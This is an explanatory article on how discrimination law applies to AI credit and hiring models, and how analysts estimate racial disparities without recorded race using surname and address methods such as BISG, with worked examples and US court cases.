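# Measuring bias in AI systems without recorded race or ethnicity: what discrimination and data protection law permit

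## Why discrimination is hard to measure when group membership is unknown

Testing an AI system for discrimination usually means comparing its results across groups, which requires a record of who belongs to each group. Very often, nobody has that record. Suppose a lender uses an AI model to score 10,000 applicants for personal loans, then approves everyone above a cut-off and refuses the rest. It holds each applicant's name, address, income, debts and repayment history, but not their race. A rejected applicant, a regulator or the lender's own compliance staff may want to know whether the model rejects Black applicants more often than white ones, and whether that would be unlawful. Race, like sex and religion, is a protected attribute, meaning that the law forbids discrimination based on it. The comparison therefore matters legally, but other laws are part of the reason the lender lacks the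 data for it.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

US law recognizes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected attribute. If the lender had programmed its model to take twenty points off every Black applicant's score, that would be disparate treatment, and the instruction would be proof of it. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral practice harms a protected group more than others without sufficient justification. Intent is irrelevant to disparate impact, as the Congressional Research Service's *What Is Disparate-Impact Discrimination?* (2025) explains.

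AI models mostly raise the second problem. Bains, a civil rights lawyer writing for the Leadership Conference's Center for Civil Rights and Technology in January 2026, points out that few developers set out to discriminate, and that models are often trade secrets or too complex to understand. An outsider who cannot inspect a model can only examine its results.

The disparate impact doctrine began with the Supreme Court's decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co* (1971). At one of its power stations, Duke Power had openly confined Black workers to the Labor Department, where the highest-paid job paid less than the lowest-paid job in the departments reserved for whites. When it dropped that policy in 1965, it began to require a high school diploma for transfer out of Labor. It also added two aptitude tests for new hires on the day the federal ban on employment discrimination took effect. The lower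 courts found no discriminatory purpose. The Supreme Court accepted that finding but ruled for the workers, because the ban also covers practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation". An employer could defend such a practice by showing business necessity, but Duke Power failed to do so. It had adopted the requirements without studying whether they predicted performance, and white employees with neither a diploma nor a test score had continued to do the work well and win promotions.

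The evidence of disparity in *Griggs* is in a footnote, and none of it came from Duke Power's own applicants. The plant had 95 employees, 14 of them Black, too few for much statistical analysis. The Court instead cited the 1960 census, in which 34% of white men in North Carolina had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. It also cited another employer's case, in which 58% of whites and 6% of Blacks had passed a set of tests that included the two Duke Power used. The Court accepted these figures in 1971, but courts have since asked for a comparison with people who were qualified and available for the job, as Bains notes, rather than with the population at large. Even the figures in *Griggs* depended on someone having recorded people's race.

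### The three steps

In 1991, Congress added the disparate impact doctrine to *Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964*, the employment statute that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces. A disparate impact case has three steps.

1. The claimant must show that the employer uses "a particular employment practice that causes a disparate impact". This first showing is the prima facie case, and without it the employer has nothing to justify.
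2. The employer must then show that the practice is job related and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the claimant can still win by showing that an alternative practice would serve the employer's needs with less disparate impact, and that the employer refuses to adopt it.

In the lender's case, the first step is to determine whether the score causes Black applicants to fare worse. The second is to determine whether the score predicts repayment, and the third is to determine whether another model would predict repayment about as well with a smaller racial gap.

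The first step is difficult because the claimant must show causation as well as an imbalance, and normally has to tie the disparity to each challenged practice separately. If the elements of a decision process "are not capable of separation for analysis", the statute provides an exception under which the whole process may count as one practice. A claimant challenging a model with hundreds of interacting inputs would presumably rely on that exception.

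Title VII covers employment. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers credit, where the legal basis for disparate-impact claims has weakened. Regulation B, which implements the Act, had referred to an "effects test" since 1977, according to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* (2026). The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed that reference effective 21 July 2026. It is unclear whether courts will agree with the Bureau that the Act itself contains no disparate-impact liability, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework* (2026). The Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans, still supports disparate-impact claims.

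The employment version is also being challenged. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion addressed to the EEOC, keeps the three steps but makes them more favorable to employers. An employer would need only a rational business purpose at step two, and its selection procedures would be presumed job related unless shown otherwise. Claimants would have to demonstrate causation from the first pleading and bring particular evidence of an equally effective alternative. According to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*, former leaders of the agency have replied that the Supreme Court has applied the statute as written for decades and found no such constitutional conflict. The opinion does not bind courts, but if its reading prevailed, more of each case would depend on steps one and three,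 which need data on race.

### The European definition

The EU counterpart of disparate impact is indirect discrimination. Under the Race Equality Directive of 2000, it occurs where an apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice "would put" people of a racial or ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage compared with others, unless the practice pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. The directive covers goods and services as well as work, so it applies to the lender.

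Because the EU definition uses the conditional "would", a claimant can argue that a rule is liable to disadvantage a group without first counting the people it has harmed. Title VII, by contrast, refers to a practice that "causes" an impact. EU law also sets no numerical threshold for a "particular disadvantage", and statistics are one permitted way of proving it.

The US and the EU also differ on who bears the burden at the third US step, showing that a less harmful alternative exists. In the EU, this question is part of the necessity test, so the lender would have to defend its choice of model once the claimant had established facts from which a court could presume discrimination. In the US, the claimant has to find the less harmful model. That usually means comparing the racial gaps that two models produce, which is hard to do from outside the company and impossible without some information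 about race.

### What the race column makes possible

Suppose for a moment that the lender did record race, and that its 10,000 applicants fall into two groups.

| Group | Applicants | Approved | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 8,000 | 4,800 | 60% |
| Black | 2,000 | 900 | 45% |
| All | 10,000 | 5,700 | 57% |

The selection-rate ratio is the lower rate divided by the higher, here 45/60, or 0.75. It is usually judged by the four-fifths rule, which comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Four federal agencies adopted the guidelines in 1978, and the EEOC (2024) still had them in its regulations. Under the rule, enforcement agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths (0.8) of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, the guidelines' term for the disparity at step one. The lender's ratio is below 0.8, as are the ratios in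 *Griggs*, which were about 0.35 for diplomas and 0.10 for the tests.

Fairness software often labels this ratio "disparate impact", which can lead users to mistake it for the full legal test. The rule is a rough guide to when agencies should look harder at a hiring process. It does not bind courts, and it does not address whether a practice is justified or has less discriminatory alternatives. It was not written for credit, although fair-lending analysts compute the same ratio.

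The guidelines also qualify the rule in both directions. A smaller gap can still count if it is significant in statistical and practical terms, and a larger one may not count if it rests on small numbers. Statistical significance asks how often a gap this large would turn up by chance if the model in fact approved both groups at the same underlying rate. Courts typically look for a probability below 5%, as Bains notes, which corresponds to a gap of roughly two standard errors. For the lender the gap is 0.15, and its standard error is

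√(0.57 × 0.43 × (1/8,000 + 1/2,000)) ≈ 0.012.

The gap is therefore about twelve standard errors wide, too wide for chance to be a serious explanation. With 80 white and 20 Black applicants and the same approval rates, the ratio would still be 0.75, but the gap would be only 1.2 standard errors, and by the same approximation chance would produce one that large more than a fifth of the time. A gap can also be statistically clear when the ratio is well above the four-fifths threshold. If the full-sized lender had approved 54% of its Black applicants, the ratio would be 0.90 and the gap would still be nearly five standard errors. For small samples, the guidelines let agencies look at a longer period or at the same procedure in use elsewhere, which is roughly what the Court did in *Griggs*.

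The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (May 2023) discussed how this kind of assessment applies to AI selection tools. Agencies have since removed such guidance from their websites, according to the Congressional Research Service. The guidelines themselves may soon be rescinded. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported in October 2026 that a proposal to rescind them had gone to the White House for review. The National Law Review had earlier given January 2027 as the projected effective date, and quoted the EEOC's statement that rescission would not affect how other agencies apply them. Even if the guidelines are rescinded, the arithmetic will remain in use, because a claimant will still need some way to show a disparity.

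### What disappears without it

Without the race column, the lender cannot compute either group's approval rate, so it cannot calculate the ratio between them or test the difference for significance. It still knows that it approved 5,700 of 10,000 applicants, and it can compare approval rates by postcode or income. It can also check whether high scorers repay more reliably than low scorers, so it still has the overall evidence for step two.

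Knowing the overall racial make-up of the applicants does little to show whether approval rates differ by race. Suppose 5,700 of 10,000 applicants were approved, and a reliable survey shows that 2,000 applicants are Black and the rest are white, without identifying them. If all the Black applicants were approved, the white approval rate is 3,700 out of 8,000, or about 46%. If none were, the white rate is about 71%. The ratio of Black to white approval rates could therefore be anything from zero to about 2.2. Narrowing that range requires linking race to outcomes, person by person or at least statistically.

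The third step cannot be carried out either. If the lender's engineers build a second model that predicts repayment equally well, they cannot tell whether it narrows the racial gap, because they cannot measure the gap in either model. A lender that wants to fix a problem therefore faces the same obstacle as a claimant who wants to prove one. It is also impossible to find out whether the model makes more mistakes about one group, for instance by refusing more Black applicants who would have repaid.

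### Why the column is missing

In the United States, Regulation B generally bars lenders from asking applicants for personal loans about their race or ethnicity. Under the Uniform Guidelines, by contrast, employers should keep records of impact by race and sex. If an employer has kept none and a group is underrepresented in the job, agencies may infer adverse impact from the missing records. Employment data may also become scarcer, because in July 2026 the EEOC (2026) proposed ending the EEO-1 to EEO-6 reports, the standard forms on which employers and other bodies report the demographics of their workforces and members.

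In the EU the obstacle is data protection. Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids the processing of certain kinds of personal data unless one of its listed exceptions applies. These special categories are:

- data revealing racial or ethnic origin
- data revealing political opinions
- data revealing religious or philosophical beliefs
- data revealing trade union membership
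- genetic data
- biometric data used to identify a person uniquely
- data concerning health
- data concerning a person's sex life or sexual orientation

The GDPR's ordinary rules apply to data on sex and age, so a European lender that records both can compare approval rates for women and men, or for younger and older applicants. Stricter rules for "special categories" of data cover race, religion and sexual orientation, as well as most information about disability, since it concerns health. EU equality law protects all of these attributes, but a company can readily check its own decisions for discrimination only by sex and age.

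Even where the law allows lenders to ask about race or ethnicity, many applicants would rather not answer, and those who suspect that lenders discriminate have an obvious reason not to. The missing answers are therefore unlikely to be random, so a disparity ratio computed from the applicants who answered may be a poor guide to the rest.

### Two meanings of "proxy"

Without the race column, anyone who wants to measure the gap has to use other information in the file, usually called a "proxy". The word has two uses that are easy to confuse. A decision proxy is a variable that a system uses to decide about people and that stands in for a protected attribute. If the lender's model marks applicants down for living in postcodes where most residents are Black, the postcode is a decision proxy for race, and deleting the race column does not stop this. A measurement proxy is information used only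 to estimate group membership, so that someone can compare outcomes between groups. An auditor uses the same postcodes as a measurement proxy when estimating which applicants are likely to be Black in order to compare approval rates.

The same postcode can serve as a decision proxy or a measurement proxy, and the two uses raise different legal concerns. A decision proxy can lead a lender to refuse an applicant a loan, so it falls under the law of disparate treatment and disparate impact. A measurement proxy does not change anyone's score, but it creates new, possibly wrong, information about the race of people who never disclosed it. In the EU, this also raises the question of whether the guess is itself special-category data. The lender already has applicants' surnames and addresses, which American analysts most often use to make such guesses.

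## Estimating race from names and addresses, and how far the estimates err

In the United States, the usual way to estimate race when it isn't recorded is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which uses a person's surname and address to calculate the probability that they belong to each racial or ethnic group. Health researchers developed it in the late 2000s to study disparities in care, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) later adopted it for fair-lending work. The estimates are used to measure bias in a score, not to calculate the score.

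### How BISG works

The calculation starts with the surname. The US Census Bureau publishes a table of the racial make-up of each common surname. Suppose 60% of people with an applicant's surname are Black and 40% are white. Before looking at the address, an analyst would put the probability that the applicant is Black at 0.6.

The address then moves that figure up or down. Bayes' rule combines the two pieces of information:

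P(race given surname and area) ∝ P(race given surname) × P(area given race)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the analyst has to rescale the results so that they add up to 1. If the applicant's area holds three times as large a share of the country's Black people as of its white people, the Black score is 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 and the white score is 0.4 × 1 = 0.4. Dividing each by their sum, 2.2, gives probabilities of about 0.82 and 0.18.

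The second factor is the share of a group's members who live in the area, which is different from the group's share of the area's population. If white people outnumber Black people five to one nationally, the area in this example is only 37.5% Black.

Multiplying the two factors is valid only if surname and area are independent given race. Among Black people, for example, surname must give no further information about where someone lives. This assumption does not hold exactly, because relatives with the same surname often live near each other, as Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) point out in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*. Broad racial categories also undermine it. McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*, give the example that Asian Americans named Gupta are more likely than other Asian Americans to have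 higher incomes and to live in the eastern United States.

BISG also assumes that census tables describe the people under study, but loan applicants are not a random sample of their neighbours. In *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race*, Fisher, Lesnik and Schäfer (2025) compared the population of the Los Angeles area with its 2023 mortgage applicants. The population was 45% Hispanic and 17% Asian or Pacific Islander, while the applicants were 17% Hispanic and 31% Asian or Pacific Islander.

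About 10% of Americans have surnames that are not in the census table, and standard BISG uses the national racial mix for them. In *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction*, Dasanaike and Imai (2026) try to fill this gap by predicting race from numerical representations of names. Outside the United States, a bigger obstacle is that few places have such a table. In *ℓBISG*, Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai (2026) propose a version that uses lists of names typical of each group, which could make the method usable in more countries.

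A common variant, BIFSG, adds first names by multiplying by a third factor, P(first name given race). If the applicant's first name is twice as common among white people as among Black people, the scores become 1.8 × 1 for Black and 0.4 × 2 for white, and the probability that the applicant is Black falls from 0.82 to 0.69. Parents choose first names, so first names tend to track income and education more closely than surnames do. McCartan and colleagues warn that adding them can push the probabilities closer to 0 or 1 while making them less reliable.

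### How often the likeliest group is wrong

North Carolina asks voters to state their race when they register, so researchers can compare the estimates with people's own answers. Xin and colleagues did this for 1.85 million voters, assigning each to the group with the highest BIFSG probability. The assignment was right for about 81% of voters overall, but for 91% of white voters and only 65% of Black voters. It classified nearly a third of the Black voters, about 140,000 people, as white. It also classified about 82,000 white voters as Black, and they made up more than a fifth of everyone assigned to that group.

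These errors are systematic. *STRATA* (2025), which presents a rival model, cites Argyle and Barber's finding that BISG often misclassifies members of racial minorities as white when they live in affluent neighbourhoods. This is a problem for lenders because the Black applicants most likely to be counted as white are also likely to be among the better credit risks.

Surname changes at marriage are another source of error. *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation* (Dasanaike, 2026) tested BIFSG on the records of more than 38 million voters in six southern states. BIFSG correctly classified 64.8% of Asian men but 55.2% of Asian women, and 85.8% of Hispanic men but 79.0% of Hispanic women. Much of the difference comes from women who took the surname of a husband from another group. North Carolina's files allow a direct test because they show the surname a voter used before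 changing it. Among Hispanic women who shared a surname with a partner of another race, BIFSG correctly classified 10.9% using the current surname and 50.6% using the earlier one.

An analyst who only compares groups can tolerate many individual errors if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about 80% of people given a 0.8 probability of being Black are Black. BISG's probabilities are often fairly well calibrated, but even perfectly calibrated probabilities can produce a badly wrong estimate of a racial gap.

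### Two ways to turn probabilities into a gap

The threshold estimator assigns each applicant to a group when the probability passes a cut-off, or simply to the most likely group, and then compares approval rates as if the assignments were certain. With a cut-off of 0.8, the applicant at 0.82 counts as Black and an applicant at 0.7 is excluded.

The weighted estimator keeps the uncertainty about each applicant's race by using probabilities as weights. An applicant with a 0.82 probability of being Black and a 0.18 probability of being white counts as 0.82 of a Black applicant and 0.18 of a white one. The estimated Black approval rate is the sum of the probabilities of being Black over approved applicants, divided by the same sum over all applicants.

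*Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) works out when each estimator goes wrong. Its first example has two neighbourhoods of 100 applicants each. The rich one has 70 members of the advantaged group and 30 of the disadvantaged group, and the poor one has the reverse. A lender approves everyone in the rich neighbourhood and nobody in the poor one, so the true approval rates are 70% and 30%, a gap of 40 points. An analyst who assigns every applicant to their neighbourhood's majority group measures a gap of 100 points. Weighting each applicant by their probability of belonging to each group, 0.7 or 0.3 depending on the neighbourhood, gives the correct gap of 40 points.

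In the second example, the lender slightly favours disadvantaged applicants within each neighbourhood, and the true gap is 10 points. The threshold estimator gives a gap of 46 points. Weighting is also wrong this time, giving about 18 points.

### Why the weighted average goes wrong

The error of the weighted estimator has a simple formula. Write A = u for membership of group u, Y for the outcome (1 if approved, 0 if refused) and Z for the proxies, here surname and address. With very many applicants, the weighted approval rate of group u approaches

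E[P(A = u given Z) × Y] / P(A = u),

where E stands for the average over all applicants. The true approval rate is

E[1(A = u) × Y] / P(A = u),

where 1(A = u) equals 1 for members of the group and 0 for everyone else. The two expressions differ only in that the first replaces actual membership with its average among people who share the same Z. Among those people, the average of a product differs from the product of the averages by the covariance, which measures how far membership and approval go together. Subtracting the second expression from the first therefore leaves

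weighted rate − true rate = −E[Cov(1(A = u), Y given Z)] / P(A = u).

For two groups, the covariance among people with the same proxies is p(1 − p) times the difference in approval rates between members and non-members, where p is the probability of membership. The bias is zero if the proxies determine race exactly, because p is then 0 or 1. It is also zero if people with the same surname and address are approved at the same rate whatever their race. Otherwise, increasing the sample size does not remove the bias.

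The lender from the previous section shows how much this can matter. It approved 60% of 8,000 white applicants and 45% of 2,000 Black ones. Suppose the applicants fall into two profiles based on their names and addresses. The 2,000 people in the first profile each have a 0.8 probability of being Black, and the 8,000 in the second each have a probability of 0.05. The probabilities are calibrated, so the first profile contains 1,600 Black applicants and the second 400. Two quite different models could produce the lender's approval rates.

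- Model A approves 60% of white applicants and 45% of Black applicants within each profile.
- Model B approves Black applicants 5 points more often than white applicants with the same profile, but approves far fewer people in the first profile, as it might if it marked down certain postcodes.

| | True gap (ratio) | Weighted estimate | Likeliest-group estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 15 points (0.75) | 8.4 points (0.86) | 11.3 points (0.81) |
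| Model B | 15 points (0.75) | 17.2 points (0.72) | 22.9 points (0.63) |

Under Model A, the average covariance between being Black and being approved is −0.0105. Dividing by the Black share of 0.2 and changing the sign gives a bias of 5.25 points, so the weighted Black approval rate is 50.25% instead of the true 45%. The weighted white rate is 1.3 points too low. Both estimators put Model A above the four-fifths threshold, although its true ratio is below it. Under Model B, both overstate the gap.

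The table also matters for the third step of a disparate impact case, the search for an alternative with less impact. The two models have the same true racial gap, but a lender that compared them using the weighted estimator would conclude that Model A's gap was half of Model B's, because the estimator's bias differs between the models and does not cancel in the comparison. The lender might then adopt Model A as the fairer choice.

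Chen and colleagues observe that, for automated decisions, if Z includes every input the model uses, then Z completely determines the outcome, so the covariance is zero and the weighted estimate is right. But in practice the auditor would need the probability of each race given an applicant's income, debts and repayment history as well as name and address, and census tables do not supply that.

### What tests against recorded race have found

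Mortgage applications are the natural test of these estimates because the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act requires lenders to record applicants' race. The CFPB's 2014 assessment of BISG used applications from 2011 and 2012. Such assessments established that BISG classifies people better than surname or address alone. Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019) point out in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* that these assessments did not examine how using BISG affects estimates of disparity. According to Fisher and colleagues, the CFPB's report also left out how the agency calculated disparities from BISG's probabilities.

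Baines and Courchane used mortgage data to examine that question the same year, in a study of auto finance for the American Financial Services Association, a lenders' trade group. They found that BISG tended to overstate racial gaps. The association had an obvious interest in that finding, but Zhang later reached a similar one, also using mortgage data.

Chen and colleagues took about 17 million mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012 and estimated race from the census tract alone, since the public data contain no surnames. The threshold estimator overstated the racial gaps in approval, and the weighted estimator understated them. The overstatement arose mainly because the threshold method identified Black and Hispanic applicants in areas where their own group predominated, and these applicants won approval less often than those living elsewhere. Raising the cut-off increased the overstatement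 and left a less representative group to study. The share of applicants whom the method could not classify rose from 6.5% at a cut-off of 0.5 to 63% at 0.9.

Car insurance gives a similar result in a different way. Xin and colleagues matched North Carolina voters in 100 ZIP codes to the average premium for a standard driver of the same age and sex in the same ZIP code, so premiums in these data could differ by race only through age, sex and place. By self-reported race, Black voters faced premiums $2.66 a month higher than white voters. When each voter was instead assigned to the most likely group, the gap was $3.42. Misclassification alone would have reduced the $2.66 gap to $1.71, because white voters labelled Black had lower premiums. But both the errors and the premiums varied with the racial make-up of ZIP codes, which more than offset this reduction. After adjustment for age, sex and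 local income, poverty and unemployment, the gap was still larger by estimated race ($2.27) than by reported race ($1.74).

The error was in the opposite direction when McCartan and colleagues estimated party registration by race for a million North Carolina voters. Black voters were 54.6 percentage points more likely than white voters to register as Democrats. The weighted estimator put the difference at 24.1 points, and assigning everyone to their likeliest group put it at 32.5. BISG had picked the right group for about 80% of these voters, but the weighted estimator still missed more than half the gap. Party registration differs sharply by race even between neighbours, as in Model A.

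Small-business lending may resemble that case more than the insurance one. Greenwald and colleagues studied loan applications made through the online marketplace Lendio between 2017 and 2019. Fisher and colleagues report that the gap in approval rates was 1.4 percentage points with the weighted estimator and 2.3 percentage points when the researchers estimated race from images.

Both sides of the old dispute over BISG were partly right. Its estimates tend to exaggerate disparities when outcomes depend mostly on where people live, and to understate them when members of different groups fare differently within the same neighbourhood. An auditor usually does not know which situation applies, because finding out would require the missing race data.

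### Ranges instead of single figures

One response is to report every racial gap in outcomes that is consistent with the data. Kallus and colleagues treat the problem as one of combining two datasets. The lender's file links outcomes to names and addresses, and the census links names and addresses to race, but no dataset links outcomes to race. For each combination of name and address, an analyst knows how many people are Black and how many people the lender approved, but not how many Black people it approved. Unless names and addresses predict race or outcome perfectly, more than one gap is consistent with the data, and more data from the same two sources will not identify the true one.

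For the lender under Model A, the Black approval rate could be anywhere from 28% to 68%, and the ratio of Black to white approval rates anywhere from 0.44 to 1.25. The first profile has 2,000 applicants, of whom 1,600 are Black and 400 are white, and 960 of them get loans. All 960 could be Black, or all 400 white applicants could have succeeded, leaving 560 Black ones. The second profile has 8,000 applicants, of whom 400 are Black, and the lender makes 4,740 loans, so anywhere from none to all of the Black applicants could have succeeded. Across both profiles, between 560 and 1,360 of the 2,000 Black applicants got loans.

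Without proxies, the ratio could have been anything from zero to about 2.2. Names and addresses narrow the range considerably, but it still includes perfect equality, so it would be weak evidence for a claimant. Such ranges become useful when the proxies are strong. Kallus and colleagues found narrow ranges when they used genetic information as a proxy for race in a study of drug dosing, and wide ones when they used location and income in mortgage lending. Even a wide range for the difference between groups is evidence of a gap if it lies entirely on one side of zero.

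Further assumptions can narrow the range. If an analyst can defend the assumption that Black applicants do no better than white applicants with the same surname and address, the weighted estimate can serve as a minimum for the gap. This assumption is much weaker than the one needed to treat the weighted estimate as correct.

Researchers have preferred a range when studying tax audits. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) does not collect taxpayers' race. Xin and colleagues note that Elzayn and colleagues therefore estimated limits on the racial difference in audit rates, in a 2025 study in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*. A range suits this setting because the choice of whom to audit may well depend on things about a taxpayer that a name and address do not reveal.

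### Estimators that correct the bias

Weighting assumes that race makes no difference to the outcome once the analyst knows a person's surname and address. BIRDiE, a method from McCartan and colleagues, assumes instead that surname makes no difference once the analyst knows race, address and any other recorded characteristics. Under this assumption, if two Black applicants live in the same area, the one called Washington is as likely to get a loan as the one called Smith. This is easier to believe than the assumption behind weighting, unless the decision-maker reacts to names themselves.

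Surnames can then serve as a natural experiment. If approval rates within an area fall steadily as surnames become more typical of Black people, the analyst can estimate the rate for Black people by extending the trend to a surname that only Black people have, and the rate for white people by extending it the other way, to a surname that only white people have. In the test on party registration, where the true difference was 54.6 points, the best version of BIRDiE gave 48.5.

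The paper that introduced BIRDiE also applies it to IRS records on the tax deduction for mortgage interest. It estimates that Black and Hispanic filers claimed the deduction much less often than white and Asian filers, and that differences in home ownership could not account for the whole disparity.

Fisher and colleagues, writing for the company Stratyfy, use ordinary regression to make a similar correction for loan approvals. The analyst regresses approval on the race probabilities, which amounts to fitting a straight line through the approval rates. For the lender under Model A, the approval rate is 48% where the probability of being Black is 0.8 and 59.25% where it is 0.05. The line through those two points reaches 45% at a probability of 1 and 60% at a probability of 0, which are the true rates.

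They tested the method on 54,248 mortgage applications from Los Angeles in 2023. Black applicants' approval rate was 86.9% of white applicants'. The weighted estimator with the standard census mix missed this ratio by 10.6 percentage points on average. Regression missed it by 2.2 points after they adjusted the census mix to match applicants' incomes. The test makes the method look somewhat better than it is, because the public data contain no surnames and they drew artificial ones at random according to race. This guaranteed that surnames had no connection with approval apart from race.

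Regression does much worse when its assumption fails. Under Model B, where postcodes affect approval directly, the regression line gives a gap of 30.6 points, which is twice the true figure and further off than either of the simpler estimators. In simulations by Fisher and colleagues, regression also did worse than the methods it was meant to replace when living in one particular area changed the chance of approval by about 30 points. BIRDiE offers some protection because it can let approval rates vary by area and compare surnames within each one. Another option is to estimate race from surnames alone, though the results are noisier.

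Dasanaike shows that the assumption about surnames also fails for married women. Asian women with white partners are less likely to register as Democrats than Asian women with Asian partners (35.4% against 51.9% of those registered with a major party), and those who share their white partner's surname tend to be classified as white. The women still identifiable as Asian are therefore unrepresentative. BIRDiE estimated the gap in Democratic registration between Asian women and Asian men at 9.4 points, when the true figure was 5.2.

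This error depends on how many women carry such surnames, how much the surname lowers their chance of being correctly identified, and how different they are from other women in their group. It tends to be largest for small groups. Leaving out surnames that women share with a partner, where no maiden name is available, cut the overstatement from 4.2 points to 1.2. But it made the estimated gender gap in turnout among Black voters less accurate, because their surnames provide useful information about race. A lender comparing approval rates for Asian women would face the same problem if those who marry outside the group have different finances from other Asian women, which seems likely enough to be worth checking.

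### What an estimate can support

These methods work best for averages over large groups. If 1,000 applicants each have a well-calibrated 0.82 probability of being Black, then about 820 of them are Black, though nobody can tell which. A lender or claimant can use such an estimate if it comes with an account of its likely error. An ordinary confidence interval is not enough because it covers only sampling error, so with a large dataset it can be very narrow and still centred on the wrong number.

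A more useful account would give the weighted and regression estimates side by side, state the racial mix assumed for the applicants, and show the range of values that remain possible without further assumptions. It would also report a test against recorded race where possible. A lender that offers both mortgages and personal loans has recorded race for its mortgage applicants, so it can run the same estimators on them and measure each one's error. Mortgage borrowers differ from other borrowers, so the size of the error may not carry over exactly. The test is still worth running because, as McCartan and colleagues stress, the data under audit cannot verify the key assumptions.

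Some analysts compare areas instead of estimating anyone's race. *Evaluating Discrimination of AI and Algorithmic Lending Decisions* (Sandy, Chance and colleagues, 2025) relates the credit scores of about 500,000 people in North Carolina to the racial make-up of their ZIP codes. It takes that make-up from both the census and mortgage applications, since people who apply for credit may not resemble the people who live nearby. The results describe how scores vary between more and less Black areas. Using them to compare Black and white borrowers requires assuming that patterns between areas also hold between people, which is not true of the lender's Model B.

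The estimated probability cannot establish that a particular applicant is Black, let alone that the lender refused her for that reason. An applicant with a 0.82 probability of being Black still has nearly a one in five chance of not being Black. A married woman's estimate may reflect her husband's ancestry more than her own, and two neighbours with the same surname receive the same estimate whatever their race.

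## How US courts have treated claims without individual race records

A claimant in a disparate impact case must show that a practice disadvantages one group more than others, but she does not have to prove the race of everyone it turned away. Since *Griggs*, courts have let claimants show this disparity with census figures, neighbourhood demographics, surveys and, in a voting case, BISG. How much this evidence helps depends a good deal on the stage of the case at which the claimant offers it.

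### What a court decides at each stage

A motion to dismiss is the easiest stage for a claimant to survive, because the judge assumes that the facts alleged in the complaint are true and asks only whether they make a violation plausible. After exchanging evidence, either side may ask for summary judgment, which the judge grants only if no reasonable judge or jury could find for the other side. At trial, the claimant has to persuade the judge or jury that the disparity probably exists and that the practice caused it.

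Expert evidence must also satisfy Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence and the Supreme Court's decision in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). The judge asks whether the expert is qualified and whether the method is relevant and reliable. Reliability can depend on whether the method has been tested and peer reviewed, its error rate, the standards governing its use and whether the field accepts it. A December 2023 amendment made explicit that the side offering the expert must show that the testimony probably meets the rule's requirements. If the judge admits an estimate, the fact-finder may consider it but need not accept it.

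Housing claims must also meet a requirement from *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015). A Dallas group argued that the state had steered tax credits for low-income housing towards mostly Black areas and away from white suburbs. The Supreme Court held 5–4 that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact, but it also imposed a "robust causality requirement". A racial imbalance alone does not establish a prima facie case. The claimant has to identify a policy and show that it caused the imbalance, so defendants are not liable for disparities they did not create.

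### General population statistics

The leading case on population figures concerns sex discrimination. Alabama refused Dianne Rawlinson a job as a prison guard because she weighed less than its 120-pound minimum. It also required guards to be at least 5 feet 2 inches tall. She had no analysis of who had applied and failed, so she relied on national figures, which showed that the two requirements together would exclude about 41% of women and less than 1% of men. Alabama objected that the figures did not describe its own applicants.

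In *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977), the Supreme Court accepted national height and weight figures. It reasoned that applicant data can mislead because people who know they fall short of a requirement may not apply. It saw no reason to think that people in Alabama differed much in height and weight from other Americans. The state could have offered better figures but did not.

That reasoning works for a rule that sets a fixed threshold on a trait already measured across the population. It is harder to apply to the lender's score, because no agency publishes data on how a private score with hundreds of inputs is distributed by race nationally. A claimant could only argue from population figures for individual inputs, such as income or credit history.

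In *The Fortune Society v. Sandcastle Towers Housing Development Fund Corp* (2019), a case in the US District Court for the Eastern District of New York, a charity that finds housing for former prisoners alleged that a 917-unit complex in Queens refused anyone with a criminal record, and that this affected Black and Latino renters most. The landlord had not regularly kept rejected applications. The parties found 1,277 files, only 116 of them rejections, and nobody knew how many were missing.

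Fortune's experts built their comparison from outside data. Christopher Wildeman estimated the lifetime risk of conviction by race. He used incarceration as a proxy for conviction, and national and state figures as proxies for local ones. The demographer Allan Parnell applied those risks to census counts for four definitions of the local housing market and four income bands. Every comparison of white with Black or Latino residents showed a statistically significant gap.

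The landlord objected that none of the evidence came from its own building, that the pool of potential tenants was wrong and that the data were too indirect. The court admitted the evidence because most of these objections concerned how much weight it deserved, not whether it was admissible. The landlord's own files were too patchy for reliable analysis, and its staff had advertised the flats with phrases such as "no criminal history", so people with records might never have applied.

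But the court denied Fortune summary judgment. It said a fact-finder might discount national incarceration figures as a guide to one complex in Queens. It also found a real dispute about whether the landlord banned applicants with criminal records, since some tenants had them. The statistical significance was probably weaker evidence than it sounds, because Parnell's test used the size of the census populations. With 200,000 people in each group, even a difference between 10% and 11% is about ten standard errors. Such a test rules out chance as the explanation for a gap in the population, but it doesn't show much about how many of the landlord's applicants the ban would exclude.

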